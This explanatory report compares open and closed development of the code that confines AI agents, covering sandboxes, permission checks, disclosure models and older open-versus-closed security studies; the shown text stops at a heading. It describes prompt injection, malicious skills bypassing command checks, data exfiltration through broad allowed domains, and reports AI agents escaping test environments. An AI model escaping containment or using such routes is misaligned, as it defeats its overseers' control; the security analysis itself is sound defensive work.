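# Open versus closed development of the code that contains AI agents

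## What agent containment code is, and what open and closed mean

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading and writing files, running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, known as agent scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions and stores the agent's memory and permissions. Containment code is the part of the scaffolding, and of the software beneath it, that limits what the agent can read, write, run or contact.

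Some developers publish their containment code and others keep it private, which reopens an old dispute in computer security. Anyone can search published code for mistakes, which helps both those who want to fix them and those who want to exploit them. Private code is harder for both groups to search. Which group gains more from publication depends on how people, and now AI systems, look for mistakes, and on how long users keep running a faulty version after a fix is available.

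### One command, from the model to the machine

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model emits a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here the command shell) and the command to run. The command has not run yet. In an ordinary program, the code determines what happens next, and an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for bugs in how it handles input. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) argues that agents are different because the model's output is itself a "control signal". Anyone who can influence that output therefore has some influence over the machine.

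A tool call first goes through a permission check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies permission rules to every tool before the tool runs, according to Anthropic's guide *Sandboxing*. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people often control through messaging apps, has a process on the user's machine that compares the text of a command with a list of allowed commands and looks for a stored approval before executing it. Because a check like this relies on the command's text, it can allow a harmless-looking command that starts a script that does something else. When the rules leave the decision to users, they get tired of clicking "approve", a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. OpenClaw describes its approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent and recommends sandboxing and host isolation to anyone who needs a strong boundary.

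A sandbox is a restricted environment that separates the command from the rest of the machine. With Claude Code's sandbox on, a command can by default write only inside the current project folder, though it can read most of the computer. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to every program the command starts. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has a similar sandbox. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, it uses the protections of macOS and Linux, and the agent can write only to folders the user has approved and has no outgoing network connection unless someone grants one.

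Now suppose the test needs a library from the internet. Claude Code's sandbox sends the request through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and allows only approved domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox limits both network and file access. Without the network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send the user's private keys to a stranger, and without the file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The proxy checks the name of the requested site but does not inspect encrypted traffic, so if a user approves a very broad domain, the agent could still send private data out through it.

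Underneath sits the isolation engine, the lower-level software that enforces the sandbox. On a laptop this is often a facility of the operating system or a small tool built on one. Services that run agents' code on servers use heavier engines, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products built on three types:

- A container runtime, such as runc, gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system.
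- A userspace kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and handles the sandboxed program's requests itself.
- A microVM monitor, such as Firecracker, runs a small virtual machine with a kernel of its own.

Their model has four layers: the agent's code, the kernel that code sees, the engine, and the host's real kernel. An escape to the host has to pass through the engine, so the engine's own access to the host kernel matters a great deal. Firecracker's filter permits 55 kinds of request to that kernel, and gVisor's permits 84. They found no such filter on the runtime process they examined in Daytona, the product they tested that uses runc. Because a container shares the host's kernel, the agent's code can also reach any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. Users can combine these protections. For example, Anthropic notes that its command sandbox can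 run inside a container or a virtual machine.

Some actions skip part of this route. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files are checked only by the permission system, and when the agent operates the user's screen, it works on the real desktop. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the host without prompts, on the assumption that the assistant serves one trusted person. If an operator turns the sandbox on, commands run with no network access and a read-only system. So two people with identical code can have very different protection, and publishing the source doesn't reduce that difference.

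### Whom the code has to stop

Containment code limits an agent's access to everything outside it, including the user's files and passwords, the network, and other people's computers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails. When it does, the containment code determines whether a harmful tool call causes damage. Three kinds of attacker have an interest in its flaws.

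One kind of attacker is an outsider who has no need for an account on the machine and uses prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it follows the attacker's instructions. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the threats its sandbox is meant to address, along with malicious code in dependencies, the outside packages that most software projects rely on.

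Those packages introduce a second attacker, someone who puts malicious code in a repository. This attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, because the hostile code runs when the agent runs the project's tests, as the user asked. OpenClaw is also exposed to similar attacks through its "skills", packs of instructions that users download from a public registry and that the agent treats as trusted. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that bypassed the command check.

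The contained model can also be the attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent under evaluation had left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had also got out of their test environments. Jason Kikta, speaking on a panel at the Institute for Security and Technology, blamed human negligence more than the models (IST, 2026, *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches*). If he is right, better-reviewed code would have been only a limited help.

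Publishing the source code may matter for this third attacker, the agent itself, because developers train models on public repositories. A model may have been trained on the source code of its own sandbox, and on notices of past flaws in it, before being run inside. Keeping the source private prevents this, but if the closed program runs on the user's computer, an agent with permission to read most of the disk can probably read the program file. Whether the agent can understand the compiled program depends on its skill.

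### Degrees of openness

Open code, in the strict sense, is source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. Closed code is source code that only its owner may read, even if users receive a compiled or compressed copy of the program. Most agents fall between the two, often with some layers open and others closed.

OpenClaw is close to the open end. Its repository dates from November 2025 and carries the permissive MIT licence, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Anyone can read its command checks and sandbox set-up. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive, with a policy for reporting security flaws. On a Mac, however, Codex CLI relies on Seatbelt, a macOS component whose source Apple does not publish. A reader of the Codex repository can check which actions the program configures Seatbelt to block, but not how well the blocking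 works.

Google released Gemini CLI in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its launch post, *Gemini CLI*, gave security as a reason, since developers could inspect the code and verify its safety for themselves. From 18 June 2026, Google moved individual users to Antigravity CLI, a proprietary program, while enterprise customers kept the old one, FOSS Force (2026) reported. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also described the change as replacing an open tool with a closed one. The Gemini CLI repository stays public under the same licence "with no changes", according to a Google post that appears in The Register's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI*. But many of the people who had a practical reason to read the code now use a different program, so keeping it open probably brings less benefit.

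Claude Code is closed, and Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page reserves all rights. Anthropic keeps a public repository under the program's name, with release notes and sample settings, but it does not contain the source. People who installed Claude Code through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, used to receive compressed JavaScript, which is tedious to read but still text. They now receive a native binary, an executable file for a particular type of machine. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates the switch to 17 April 2026, and Anthropic (2026) adds that its standalone installer was already delivering that binary. The npm package itself now contains little more than an installer. Tech Dev Notes, a site that displays the contents of a later version, shows a 221-line script that puts the binary in place. The binary is harder to read casually, but analysis is still possible, and closed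 source can also leak, as Claude Code's once did.

Anthropic has released Claude Code's sandbox runtime as an open source package for other developers to use in their own agents. Anyone can read the layer that confines Claude Code's commands, but the permission check in front of it remains private. A simple count of flaws in "open" and "closed" agents would class Claude Code as closed and overlook its open sandbox layer.

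Hosted services are the hardest to inspect. Codex Web, OpenAI's cloud agent, runs on machines the user does not control, so the user never receives the program and an outsider can only test it remotely. Publishing the source code does not always solve this problem. E2B's code is public, and someone who runs it on their own servers can look up which version of Firecracker it installs. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who included E2B in their comparison, found that users cannot see the version on E2B's own cloud.

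The right to change code matters as well as the right to read it. An OpenClaw user who learns of a flaw can, with enough skill, fix their own copy the same day, while a Claude Code user has to wait for Anthropic to release a fix. Users of a hosted service also have to wait, but they don't have to install anything once the provider has updated its servers.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, lets someone cross a boundary that the software is meant to enforce. It usually goes through seven events. A developer introduces it, usually without noticing. Someone finds it. A well-meaning finder reports it to the developer; for Claude Code, they use a form on HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes. The developer fixes the code, releases a version that contains the fix, and publishes an advisory, which is a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions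 and the repaired one. Many advisories carry a CVE, a public catalogue number that scanning tools look for. Finally, users install the new version; the fix doesn't protect them until they do.

The sequence does not always hold, and the different models of disclosure are really different orders of the same events.

| Model | Order of events once someone has found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | private report, fix in the code, release and announcement together, installation |
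| Silent fix | fix in the code, release, installation by whoever happens to update; announcement much later or never |
| Uncoordinated disclosure | announcement, fix in the code, release, installation |

Coordinated disclosure aims to warn users about a flaw and give them the fix on the same day. A silent fix comes with no warning, so users who update only for security reasons see no reason to install it. Uncoordinated disclosure alerts both users and attackers before a fix is available. The table omits the case where an attacker finds the flaw and tells nobody.

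Open and closed programs differ in how well they can keep to these orders. In an open project that develops in public, a fix becomes visible when the developer adds it to the repository, which may be days before it is released. A careful reader can work out the flaw from the fix, so the project has in effect disclosed the flaw early. The owner of a closed program can keep the fix hidden until release. After that, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, which is slower but gives the same kind of clue.

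Events for different flaws can also overlap. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, researchers filed 150 advisories against OpenClaw in the second half of February 2026, while the project was still merging fixes for an earlier batch of 73. The last event can also involve several steps. When the flaw is in an isolation engine, the engine's developers must release a fix and the makers of each agent product must adopt it before users can install it. Some products pin the engine, which keeps it at one version until somebody changes the setting.

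Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. The exposure window is the time during which the system runs a flawed version that attackers are able to exploit. The two overlap, but the exposure window starts before any fix exists if an attacker finds the flaw first. Patch lag can also last for years without harm if no attacker ever works out the flaw.

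Arguments about open code tend to conflate who finds flaws first with how soon fixes reach users. Access to source code directly affects whether people who would report a flaw find it before people who would exploit it, because it changes how much effort both groups need to search. How soon fixes reach users depends less on access to the source than on automatic updates, version pins, clear advisories and the patience of whoever runs the machine. Even if a developer learns of a flaw before anyone exploits it, users can remain exposed for months if the fix is slow to reach them. At a panel held by IST, the security specialist Bob Lord complained that the burden of staying safe falls on the operators of software and asked how to shift it back to the manufacturers.

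## Theoretical models of who gains from published code

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy knows how their cipher works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Modern encryption works this way. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) describes the widely used RSA cipher as an odd combination of open and closed, because anyone may study and attack the algorithm while each user guards a private key.

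For an agent, the principle means that a sandbox should stay secure even if the attacker, or the agent itself, has read all of the sandbox's source code. Passwords and access tokens still have to stay secret. A company can follow the principle without publishing anything, by designing the sandbox as if the source were public. The principle doesn't imply that anyone will find the flaws in a published program, or that a company whose program already has flaws should publish it.

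A case from banking shows why that second matter needs its own theory. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors whose design few outsiders had examined. Anderson recounts in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity may have protected the banks for those 20 years, or it may have preserved flaws that early readers would have caught. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how much an open design would have helped attackers and how much it would have helped defenders.

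### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that in an ideal world, publishing code makes no difference to its security. His argument comes from reliability growth theory, which studies how software fails less often as testers remove its bugs.

Each flaw in the model has a rate ε, the chance that one hour of random testing finds it. A flaw with a rate of 1 in 10 turns up after about ten hours, and one with a rate of 1 in a million after about a million. The chance that a flaw is still there after t hours is e^(−εt), which stays close to 1 until t approaches 1/ε and then falls quickly. So after t hours testers have found nearly all the flaws that take much less than t hours to find, and almost none that take much more.

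The chance of finding some flaw in the next hour is the sum of the rates of the surviving flaws. Suppose the flaws are spread evenly across scales of difficulty, with as many that take 10 to 100 hours as take 100 to 1,000. The density of flaws at rate ε is then K/ε, where K reflects how good the code was to begin with, and the sum becomes

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

Anderson argues in an appendix that a large, tested program will behave this way over a wide range of t. The result also fits engineers' experience that a program needs about 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures, a pattern noted in a 1980s study of IBM mainframes.

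Anderson models closed code by assuming that L hours of work without the source find only as much as one hour with it (Anderson writes λ for L). The table shows an example with K = 1, t = 10,000 and L = 10.

| | Open code | Closed code |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing so far | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The same, in hours with the source | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of finding a flaw in an hour with the source | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
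| What an attacker's hour is worth | 1 hour | 1/10 hour |
| Chance of finding a flaw per attacker hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Closing the code leaves more flaws in it but makes them harder to find, and the two effects cancel out for any value of L.

The two systems are no longer equally safe, however, if the closed source leaks. An hour of the attacker's work then counts as a full hour, but the past testing is still as thin as it was, so the attacker's chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Anderson doesn't discuss leaks, but this follows from the third row of the table. The safety of a closed program tested mainly by outsiders therefore depends on its source staying closed, and Claude Code's did not stay entirely closed.

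Anderson compared the theorem to a result about auctions, in reply to readers who took it to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. In theory, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. Yet governments that sold mobile phone spectrum under slightly different rules raised hugely different sums, because real bidders did not meet the theory's assumptions. The theorem about code is useful in the same way, because people can use it to identify which assumptions to check.

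### When the owner has the source and attackers don't

The effects cancel only if testers and attackers have the same handicap. A closed program's own staff don't have it, because they can read the source. If they do all the testing, the attacker's chance per hour is K/(Lt). With the numbers above, that is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the chance for open code with the same amount of testing.

Anderson derives this figure too but thinks it matters little in the long run. A big commercial product might have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones, whose combined effort would soon exceed the inside work even if L were 100. This argument is plausible for ordinary bugs, which users run into by accident, but less convincing for containment code, since someone who never tries to get out of a sandbox will rarely learn that it has a hole. Rescorla notes in *Is finding security holes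 a good idea?* that vulnerabilities in general are often hard to trigger unintentionally, so people have to look for them.

The following extension is not in Anderson's papers. Suppose publishing the code attracts outside testers, who raise the total hours of testing to m times what the owner would have done alone. The attacker's chance of success per hour is then K/(mt) against the open program and K/(Lt) against the closed one, so the open program is safer only when m exceeds L.

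Anderson cites an estimate that L is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. At L = 5, publication is a net benefit only if outsiders put in more than four hours of work for every hour the owner does, and at L = 10, more than nine. That is a lot of outside work if the owner is a well-funded AI company, but not if the owner is a single programmer with a popular project.

Two refinements make the test harder for open code to pass. The first is that closed programs also have outside testers, such as the people who report flaws in Claude Code through HackerOne. If they work s hours for every hour the owner spends testing, the closed program's rate falls to K/((L + s)t), and m has to exceed L + s. (When s is very large and publication would attract no new testers, the two rates are almost equal, which is Anderson's original result.) The second is that publication may increase the hours attackers spend.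 The rates are per attacker hour, so if those hours double, the open program's rate has to be less than half the closed program's.

Many companies build on the same isolation engines, such as gVisor or Firecracker, and those with security teams have their own reasons to read the source. That raises m for the engines, but it does less for the thousands of lines in each agent that set up the engine and decide which commands to allow. Anderson points out that testing is boring, that volunteers mostly want to fix failures that irritate them, and that the scrutiny code actually gets is what matters. Sandbox configuration is probably about as dull as his example in the 2002 paper, smartcard drivers for Linux, which he says an enemy government might study far more closely than any volunteer would.

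In Anderson's model, newly added code causes most failures, so a product that changes every week keeps losing the benefit of earlier code review. The model also assumes that the developer fixes each flaw as soon as someone finds it. A project that receives 150 advisories in half a month, as OpenClaw did, will struggle to do that, and testing hours that end in an unread report add nothing to m.

L depends on what attackers can obtain. Claude Code's move from compressed JavaScript to a native binary probably raised L somewhat, and L should be higher still for a hosted service that never releases its program. L also depends on the kind of flaw. An attacker can study a permission check by giving it commands and seeing which ones it allows, so having the source may save little time. A subtle memory error in an isolation engine is much harder to find by trial and error. AI systems that can read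 compiled code lower L, but they also raise m if defenders run them on public repositories.

A single average for L hides some advantages that attackers get from source code. They can see which parts are new, and experienced testers know that most bugs are in new code. They can also check quickly whether a newly published type of attack works on the program. After each new technique appears, open code may be more exposed until its maintainers have made the same check, which Anderson calls a transient effect. People are still inventing new types of attack on agents, so these periods of exposure could follow one another closely.

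### Whether two people find the same flaw

Extra testing protects users only if testers find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Anderson gives an extreme example in which they probably won't. A system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about 0.1 per cent.

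The K/t curve gives a very different result. Doubling t halves the attacker's chance, so another t hours of testing removes half of what the attacker would have found next. The results differ because of how much the flaws vary in difficulty. When some are much easier to find than others, everyone finds the easy ones first and finders overlap a lot, whereas they hardly overlap when all are equally hard.

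Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, used the second possibility to question whether people should look for flaws in the first place. Rescorla's 2004 paper starts with a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the developer publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners have not updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there is a chance p that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The attacker then exploits it in private for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until it comes to light and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

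p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the private attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80 per cent, but if they would do four times as much, it only has to be above 20 per cent.

To estimate p, Rescorla checked whether the supply of flaws was running out, in which case finders should discover fewer over time. Rescorla used records from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to examine two closed operating systems (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open ones (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). None showed a reliable decline in discoveries. When Rescorla grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years at best, though a later section of the paper uses three and a half.

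Rescorla argues that even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, a loss several years from now counts for less than a loss today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause losses about 12 per cent greater than discovery by a researcher for reporting to make sense, and at a rate of 12 per cent a year, about 52 per cent greater. Rescorla doubts that the gap is even 10 per cent, because private attacks tend to come to light within about a month, while unpatched machines stay vulnerable for far longer.

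Rescorla's paper is about reporting flaws, but a footnote connects this to open and closed source. If a developer can fix a flaw without revealing it, users get the fix without the attacks that follow public disclosure. Rescorla thought this was generally impossible for open source but might be possible for closed source, for example by including the fix in a routine update. It would fail if attackers could work out the flaw by studying the update. So if rediscovery is rare, closed code has an advantage that is missing from Anderson's model.

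Other security specialists immediately disputed the low value of p. Cramer (2004), writing on the Bugtraq mailing list, objected that Rescorla had inferred the low value from a large stock of bugs and a small number of finds. On a cryptography list, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that long experience suggested that others are likely to find the same bugs one person finds. Rescorla (2004) conceded that independent rediscovery was an open and understudied question. In a later message, quoted in Wash (2004), Simon attributed the overlap to "a sort of critical mass of interest" and to ideas about where to look.

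Later data went against Rescorla. Anderson and Moore report in *Information Security Economics* that Andy Ozment found that flaws in FreeBSD were likely to be rediscovered. Ozment and Stuart Schechter also found that the rate of new disclosures in FreeBSD's unchanged core had fallen over six years, the kind of slowdown Rescorla had looked for and not found. FreeBSD is only one carefully maintained operating system, so it would be rash to estimate a figure for agent software from it.

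Rediscovery is probably common in the command checks of a new agent, because the code is young and many people are looking at it, most of whom will try the same tricks first. Years of testing have removed the easy flaws from an old isolation engine, so two experts may search it for months and find different flaws. Extra readers would then help users of the agent more than users of the engine. Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone is also weaker for agents because it covers only new examples of known types of flaw. Rescorla accepts that research into new types may well be worthwhile.

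C_pub also differs between products. A hosted service can update its own servers before anyone publishes the flaw, which brings C_pub close to zero, so even a small chance of rediscovery justifies reporting it. For an agent installed on a million laptops, C_pub depends on how quickly the owners install the update.

### Attacks that can be repeated

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, asked instead when secrecy works. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but will not catch anyone who has already seen it or been told about it. How long a hidden defence lasts depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn.

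Software usually does badly on all three. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and its designer has set traps on eleven of them that permanently freeze the program. An attacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it. An attacker with many copies can try all twelve and post the answer online, as video game players post guides to difficult levels.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, turned this into a grid based on how much disclosure helps each side.

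| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already out | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the people who need it, carefully |

According to Swire, the open-source position assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire expected secrecy to be useful more often than open-source advocates admit, because at least one of these assumptions often fails. The grid's weakness is that it ranks its factors only as high or low, without numbers. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model "semi-mathematical" for this reason. The grid can help someone classify a case, but not work out how many extra readers would make publication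 worthwhile.

It does separate cases that the formulas treat alike. An attacker can install a local agent such as Codex CLI and attack that copy indefinitely without anyone noticing, so hidden tricks in its sandbox won't stay hidden for long. If the agent is hosted, the host can notice repeated attempts and block the account. In an exchange preserved in Aitel (2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary, and Swire replied that this isn't so when the program is on somebody else's system.

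Surveillance is Swire's main exception. A trespasser discovers a pit by falling into it but can walk past a hidden camera without learning it is there. By that reasoning, a company could publish its sandbox code and still gain from hiding the rules it uses to monitor agents for suspicious behaviour, as long as the monitor doesn't react in a way the agent can observe.

When the attacker is the agent itself and it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, every attempt is something like its first, which should favour hidden defences. That advantage disappears if the agent can read notes from previous sessions, or if its training data included accounts of how other agents escaped.

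A company's decision to keep its code closed is weak evidence that secrecy makes the code safer, because companies have other reasons to keep code secret. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats protecting trade secrets as a motive separate from security. In the 2001 draft, Swire also expected firms with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society.

### Finders who report and users who install

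The models above mostly assume that people who find flaws report them, and the m in the earlier formula counts only hours whose results reach the developer. Suppose outsiders spend nine hours on an open program for every hour of the owner's, which gives m = 10. If only half of the outsiders' hours lead to reports, m is 5.5. Anyone who sells a flaw to attackers is helping them instead of the developer. Users may also leave the searching to others. Anderson cites work by the economist Hal Varian showing that when security depends on everyone's total effort, people contribute less than would be best for the group, although the total still grows as more people join.

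Once a report arrives, the developer has to act on it. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's group once told a company about a flaw nine months before publishing it, and the company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) asked in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* how much notice a developer should get before a flaw is made public. In their model, a public body such as the US coordination centre CERT/CC sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the developer then decides when to release a fix. Because the developer bears only part of its customers' losses, it tends to release the fix later than would be best for everyone. Suppose a week's delay saves the developer $30,000 in engineering costs and costs customers $100,000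 in expected attacks. A developer that bears a fifth of those losses gains $10,000 by waiting, but the delay causes a combined loss of $70,000. A shorter protected period makes waiting more expensive for the developer, so the fix comes sooner, but if the period ends before the fix is ready, customers are exposed to attackers who now know about the flaw.

Their answer fits closed code best, because a fix in a public repository can end the protected period early. To keep the full period, an open project has to prepare security fixes in private, temporarily working as a closed project would.

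Secrecy during the protected period is less useful if attackers can easily find flaws on their own. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between developers, users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker needs little effort to search for an unknown flaw. AI is making that search easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure in this model.

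Finally, users have to install the fix. Anderson notes that it can be quite rational for a customer to put off an update that might break an important system.

For such a user, the K/t curve stops improving on the day of the last update. Every flaw that testers find afterwards becomes public, so attackers no longer have to search for it. A high m then harms that user, because more testers means more published flaws in the version the user still runs.

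## Older comparisons of open and closed software

The theoretical models depend on how many hours testers and attackers spend on a program, which nobody records. Researchers have had to use other records, such as lists of published flaws, logs of attacks and the edit histories of open projects. The best-known studies appeared between 2006 and 2014 and covered browsers, servers and operating systems.

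### Published flaws in 17 packages

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared security flaws in 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, choosing products that did similar jobs. The data on flaws came from the US National Vulnerability Database, a government catalogue of CVEs, as it stood in January 2009. Schryen checked by hand which versions each flaw affected, then searched vendors' sites and public databases for a fix.

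The sample had one closed product, made by Microsoft, and one open product for each of four kinds of program. Each cell gives the closed product's figure first.

| Closed and open product | Days between published flaws | Median severity (0 to 10) | Share of flaws with no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 2 | 13 / 5 | 6.8 / 6.4 | 66% / 20% |
| Outlook Express 6, Thunderbird 1 | 121 / 14 | 5.1 / 6.8 | 65% / 5% |
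| IIS 5, Apache 2 (web servers) | 41 / 41 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 48% / 26% |
| Microsoft Office 2003, OpenOffice 2 | 19 / 63 | 9.3 / 7.6 | 4% / 21% |

The first measure is the average gap between published flaws, calculated as the number of days since a product's release divided by the number of flaws published in that time. Neither type of software does consistently better on it. Among the five operating systems, Apple's closed Mac OS X had the shortest gap, at under 5 days, and two versions of Windows had the longest, at about 9, with two Linux distributions in between. Closed products also had the shortest and longest gaps among the databases, with Oracle's at 30 days and IBM's DB2 at 136, and the open MySQL and PostgreSQL in between. An earlier conference paper, *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009), reported shorter gaps for open software in half the cases and no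 difference in the others, which is hard to reconcile with OpenOffice's 63 days.

A long gap between published flaws can mean that a program has few flaws or that few people are looking for them. Schryen warned against ranking products on this measure because it doesn't adjust for a program's size or popularity. It can be misleading, as with the two email programs. Outlook Express had 23 published flaws and Thunderbird had 110, but 15 of the flaws in Outlook Express had no fix, compared with 6 in Thunderbird, so a user who kept up with updates would have had more known, unfixed flaws in Outlook Express.

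Flaws in the open software looked somewhat less severe. The typical median severity score was 5.7 for the open packages and 6.8 for the closed ones, and the typical share of highly severe flaws was 30 per cent against 46 per cent. If openness made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time for the first measure and 6 per cent for the second. Both figures are above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so Schryen reported no significant difference. However, a test on only 17 packages can easily miss a real difference.

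Open packages also had a smaller share of unfixed flaws, with a median of 17.6 per cent against 30.4 per cent for closed ones. But the closed products ranged from 4 to 66 per cent. Apple, Oracle and IBM left few flaws unfixed. Microsoft fixed nearly everything in Office but only about a third of the flaws in its browser and email program, generally choosing the more severe ones. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open, and that vendors need stronger economic incentives to fix flaws. Open development did seem to prevent "extremely bad" patching. The conclusion about vendors is convincing for patching, because one company's products differed so much. But six of the nine closed products came from Microsoft, so the sample can't separate the effect of closed code from the effect of Microsoft's own practices.

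The study's main weakness is that the database contains only published flaws. If a closed vendor finds a flaw in its own code and fixes it silently, the count doesn't change, whereas an outsider might notice the same fix in an open repository and request a CVE. Closed products may therefore look more secure than they are. The database's dates were also too unreliable for Schryen to measure how long each fix took, and therefore how long users were exposed.

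Scanning the code directly relies less on published reports. iTnews' *Open source bugs fixed faster than commercial software* reports that Veracode, which tests software security, rated 24 per cent of open programs and 23 per cent of commercial ones as acceptable. Severe flaws were more common in the open programs, but their developers fixed bugs faster. Veracode has a commercial interest in finding that most software needs testing, but that applies equally to both kinds.

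### Attacks on flaws after publication

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied what attackers did once a flaw was known. The data covered two years and about 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of SecureWorks, a security company. These systems watch network traffic for signs of attack. Ransbotham linked the alerts to known flaws and classified the affected products by hand as open or closed. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reported in 2010 that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open software than in closed software, started about three days sooner, and made more attempts. The attacks also spread roughly 50 per cent further.

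Ransbotham's explanation was that source code helps attackers turn a known flaw into a working attack. Consistent with this, attacks came sooner and spread further when a signature (a pattern that a detection system uses to recognise an attack) was available. Ransbotham suggested that attackers were working backwards from the signatures. Part of the effect could also come from measurement, since a detection system notices more attacks when it has a signature to match.

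Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, objected that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress, the open-source blogging software, could skew the whole study. One flaw can generate an enormous number of alerts, so this is a serious problem for the number of attack attempts. It is a smaller problem for the finding that flaws in open-source software were more likely to be attacked at all, provided each flaw counts once. Later figures from the security firm RiskSense suggest that attackers concentrate on a few projects. Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often* reported that 3.3 per cent of 2,694 flaws in 54 open-source projects had published attack code, but that the share was at least 10 per cent in the most-targeted projects. An average across open-source projects may therefore describe few of them well.

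Aitel also pointed out that Microsoft released its fixes in batches. An attacker needed only one working attack to break into machines without the latest batch, so the other flaws it fixed might go unused. Open projects tended to release each fix when it was ready, which gave attackers a reason to work on each flaw separately. Comparing how often individual flaws were exploited would therefore make closed software look safer than it was.

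This second objection applies more broadly than the one about WordPress, because it affects the count of attacked flaws and Microsoft made so much of the closed software in use. It may also affect the timing, if attackers return to the leftover flaws weeks later and lengthen the average delay. But it doesn't fully explain the three-day gap, since an attacker who needs only one flaw from the batch still has good reason to exploit it quickly. An open project could also release its fixes in batches, so any advantage from batching comes from release policy rather than closed development, as with Schryen's result on patching.

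Aitel also complained that the study ignored attacks on unpublished flaws and that alert data are likely to be skewed. Either problem could have biased the results towards open or closed software. Aitel did not reanalyse the data but believed that a better analysis would contradict Ransbotham. The general finding that access to source code speeds up attacks on known flaws remains plausible, but there is little reason to trust the figures of three days and 50 per cent for other clients or other years.

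Ransbotham didn't conclude that open software is less secure. Xakep (2010) lists several reservations, including that open projects may catch more flaws before release and that the remaining flaws may be less important. In LinuxInsider's *When It Comes to Security, Openness Isn’t Always a Virtue*, Ransbotham said that the benefits of transparency probably "far outweigh this cost". In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham (2016) also distinguishes the benefit of openness before release from its possible harm afterwards. Suppose open development removed half of a program's flaws before release, and attacks on each remaining flaw spread 50 per cent further. The total spread would still be a quarter lower than for the closed version. We can't tell from the alert data whether removing anything like half of the flaws is realistic.

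### Whether many readers find the flaws

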